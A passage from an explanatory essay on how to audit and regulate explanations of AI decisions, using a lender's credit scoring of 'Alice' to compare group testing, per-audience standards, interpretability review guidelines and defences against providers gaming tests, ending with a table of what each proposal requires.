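At Alice's lender, women applicants earn €38,000 on average and men €52,000, and both have worked for five years on average. The average woman scores 38 + 25 = 63 and the average man 52 + 25 + 20 = 97. Income accounts for 14 points of the 34-point gap and the bonus for men accounts for the other 20, but the lender could blame the whole gap on income.

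An auditor can separate the two by resubmitting applications with only the gender changed, but that test can miss a gap caused by another criterion. Suppose the lender drops the bonus for men and instead gives 20 points for experience in the building trade. Changing an applicant's gender now has no effect, but a comparison of real men and women still shows a gap. An auditor should therefore run both tests before looking for an innocent explanation.

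Small groups are also hard to test accurately. In a group of 50 people with an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and a lender may not record race or religion. Even a perfect group test wouldn't show Alice why the lender refused her, so it can't replace the explanation she is legally entitled to.

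Huang and Hooker were writing for company leaders, who can simply ask for the records. Outsiders would need a legal right to them.

### Standards for each reader, and for researchers

The proposals so far mostly assume that an explanation is either good or bad. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, would assess explanation methods on five separate dimensions:

- how well the people affected understand the explanation
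- how well auditors understand it
- how accurately it represents the model's behaviour
- how much it helps someone correct unwanted behaviour
- whether the method works on the largest models

A simple letter could then do well for Alice but badly for an auditor, who can handle statistics and needs more detail. Chung and colleagues likewise think any rule should centre on the audience and context. They cite the US requirement that lenders state their principal reasons for refusing credit, which they consider effective because it covers a narrow activity.

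Separate standards could give the provider more ways to avoid scrutiny. Alice's lender could call its letter an explanation for applicants, leave out gender for simplicity, and put the formula in a technical file that she never sees. Krutský and colleagues want the five dimensions evaluated jointly, but they don't specify weights or minimum scores. A sensible minimum would let a simple version leave out detail but not a factor that could have changed the decision. An auditor could check this by comparing the two versions.

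Claims about how large models work internally need a different kind of standard, because few people besides researchers can assess them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Someone deciding whether to use such a network in a hospital would have had no good way to choose between the first two.

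Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticism of published work, and gradually turn what they learn into shared guidelines. One guideline would require researchers to report results on a random sample or the full dataset instead of favourable examples. Another would have them run their method on a meaningless baseline, such as a network with random weights, to check that it finds no patterns there. Software would track which claims depend on which evidence and warn readers when an assumption fails. Precedents include a 2001 standard in biology for reporting experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

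Some researchers would say that a method for steering a model needs no guidelines if it works. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. They promise minimal rules that the community can drop, in response to those who fear that standards will stifle a young field. They also warn that a study could pass a checklist and seem more rigorous than it is.

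Finding people to do the checking may be harder than writing the rules. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet and that researchers get little credit for verifying others' work. They hope that a public record of good reviews could serve as a kind of CV. Even if it does, outsiders can't replicate a company's experiment on a model whose internals they aren't allowed to inspect.

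### When the measure becomes a target

All of these proposals face the objection that people who know how they will be judged start optimising for the test, a tendency often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Hase and Potts's training shows how this could happen with explanations. It greatly improved a model's score on hint tests, but the model's explanations barely improved elsewhere. Hase and Potts weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a company with a certificate at stake would have more reason to stop once its model scored well on the test.

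One proposal is to keep the test cases secret so that a provider can't patch known cases, but repeated attempts weaken this protection. Suppose a secret test has 200 cases and a provider submits 20 versions of an explanation method, each with a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 76% on average through luck alone. The test body should therefore limit the number of attempts or confirm a good result on new cases.

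Using several measures can also help, depending on how the regulator combines them. Suppose a bad explanation has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the provider may choose which result to report, it has a 67% chance of finding a pass. If the explanation must pass all five, the chance falls to 0.03%, but a good explanation with a 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. In practice the tests are related, so five passes can be much weaker evidence than five independent passes would be. Measures can also rank explanations differently. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, no explanation came first on all three measures.

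Rotation, in which the regulator replaces the tests every year or so, gives providers less reason to tune a method to any one test. It also makes results from different years hard to compare, though the regulator could keep some old cases for one more year to link the scores. Rotation achieves little if every new test uses the same formula, because providers can tune their methods to that formula.

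These replies make gaming harder but not impossible. A better defence may be to choose measures that a provider can't improve without doing roughly what the regulator wants. The debt score is a poor measure by this standard, since a company can improve it by installing another explanation program. A company can improve its results on a test of real decisions only by changing those decisions. A lender could still equalise its approval rates by offering women tiny loans at high interest, so the auditor would have to compare the terms as well.

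### What each proposal would require

Most proposals are compatible. The main conflict is between Bordt and colleagues, who would stop relying on post-hoc explanations in disputes, and those who would score or standardise such explanations. A regulator could avoid part of that conflict by requiring the letter to Alice but never accepting it as evidence that the model is fair.

| Proposal | Provider | Auditor | Regulator | Combines well with |
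|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scores | Submits its method for scoring and reports every result | Runs the tests on cases the provider hasn't seen | Fixes the metrics, settings and pass marks, and replaces the tests regularly | A fixed recipe, which leaves fewer settings to tune |
| Fixed recipe | Declares its full specification in advance and keeps logs, seeds and old models | Reruns a random sample and looks for choices that hide a factor | Chooses or approves the recipe for each use | Tests on real groups, which can expose a bias that the recipe hides |
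| No reliance on post-hoc explanations between opponents | Opens the model to queries | Tests the model directly and ignores the provider's account | Gives applicants a way to trigger a test, and bans opaque models where it will allow no discretion | Readable models and tests on real groups; conflicts with using scores or recipes as proof in a dispute |
| Readable models | Builds a readable model or shows that it tried, and discloses it to the auditor | Reads the model and looks for inputs that stand in for protected traits | Decides which uses require one and how much accuracy to give up | All the others, though not for most uses of language models |
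| Tests on real groups | Hands over decisions, terms and group data | Compares groups, then changes one characteristic at a time | Grants access to the data and decides which gaps need a justification | All the others |
| Standards for each reader | Writes versions for applicants and auditors that don't contradict each other | Checks the simple version against the detailed one | Sets a minimum for accuracy that applies to every version | Common scores and a fixed recipe |
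| Review guidelines for research on model internals | Publishes enough for others to repeat its experiments, including failures | Repeats key experiments and traces what each claim depends on | Consults the guidelines without treating them as a certificate | Common scores for tools that read a model's internals |
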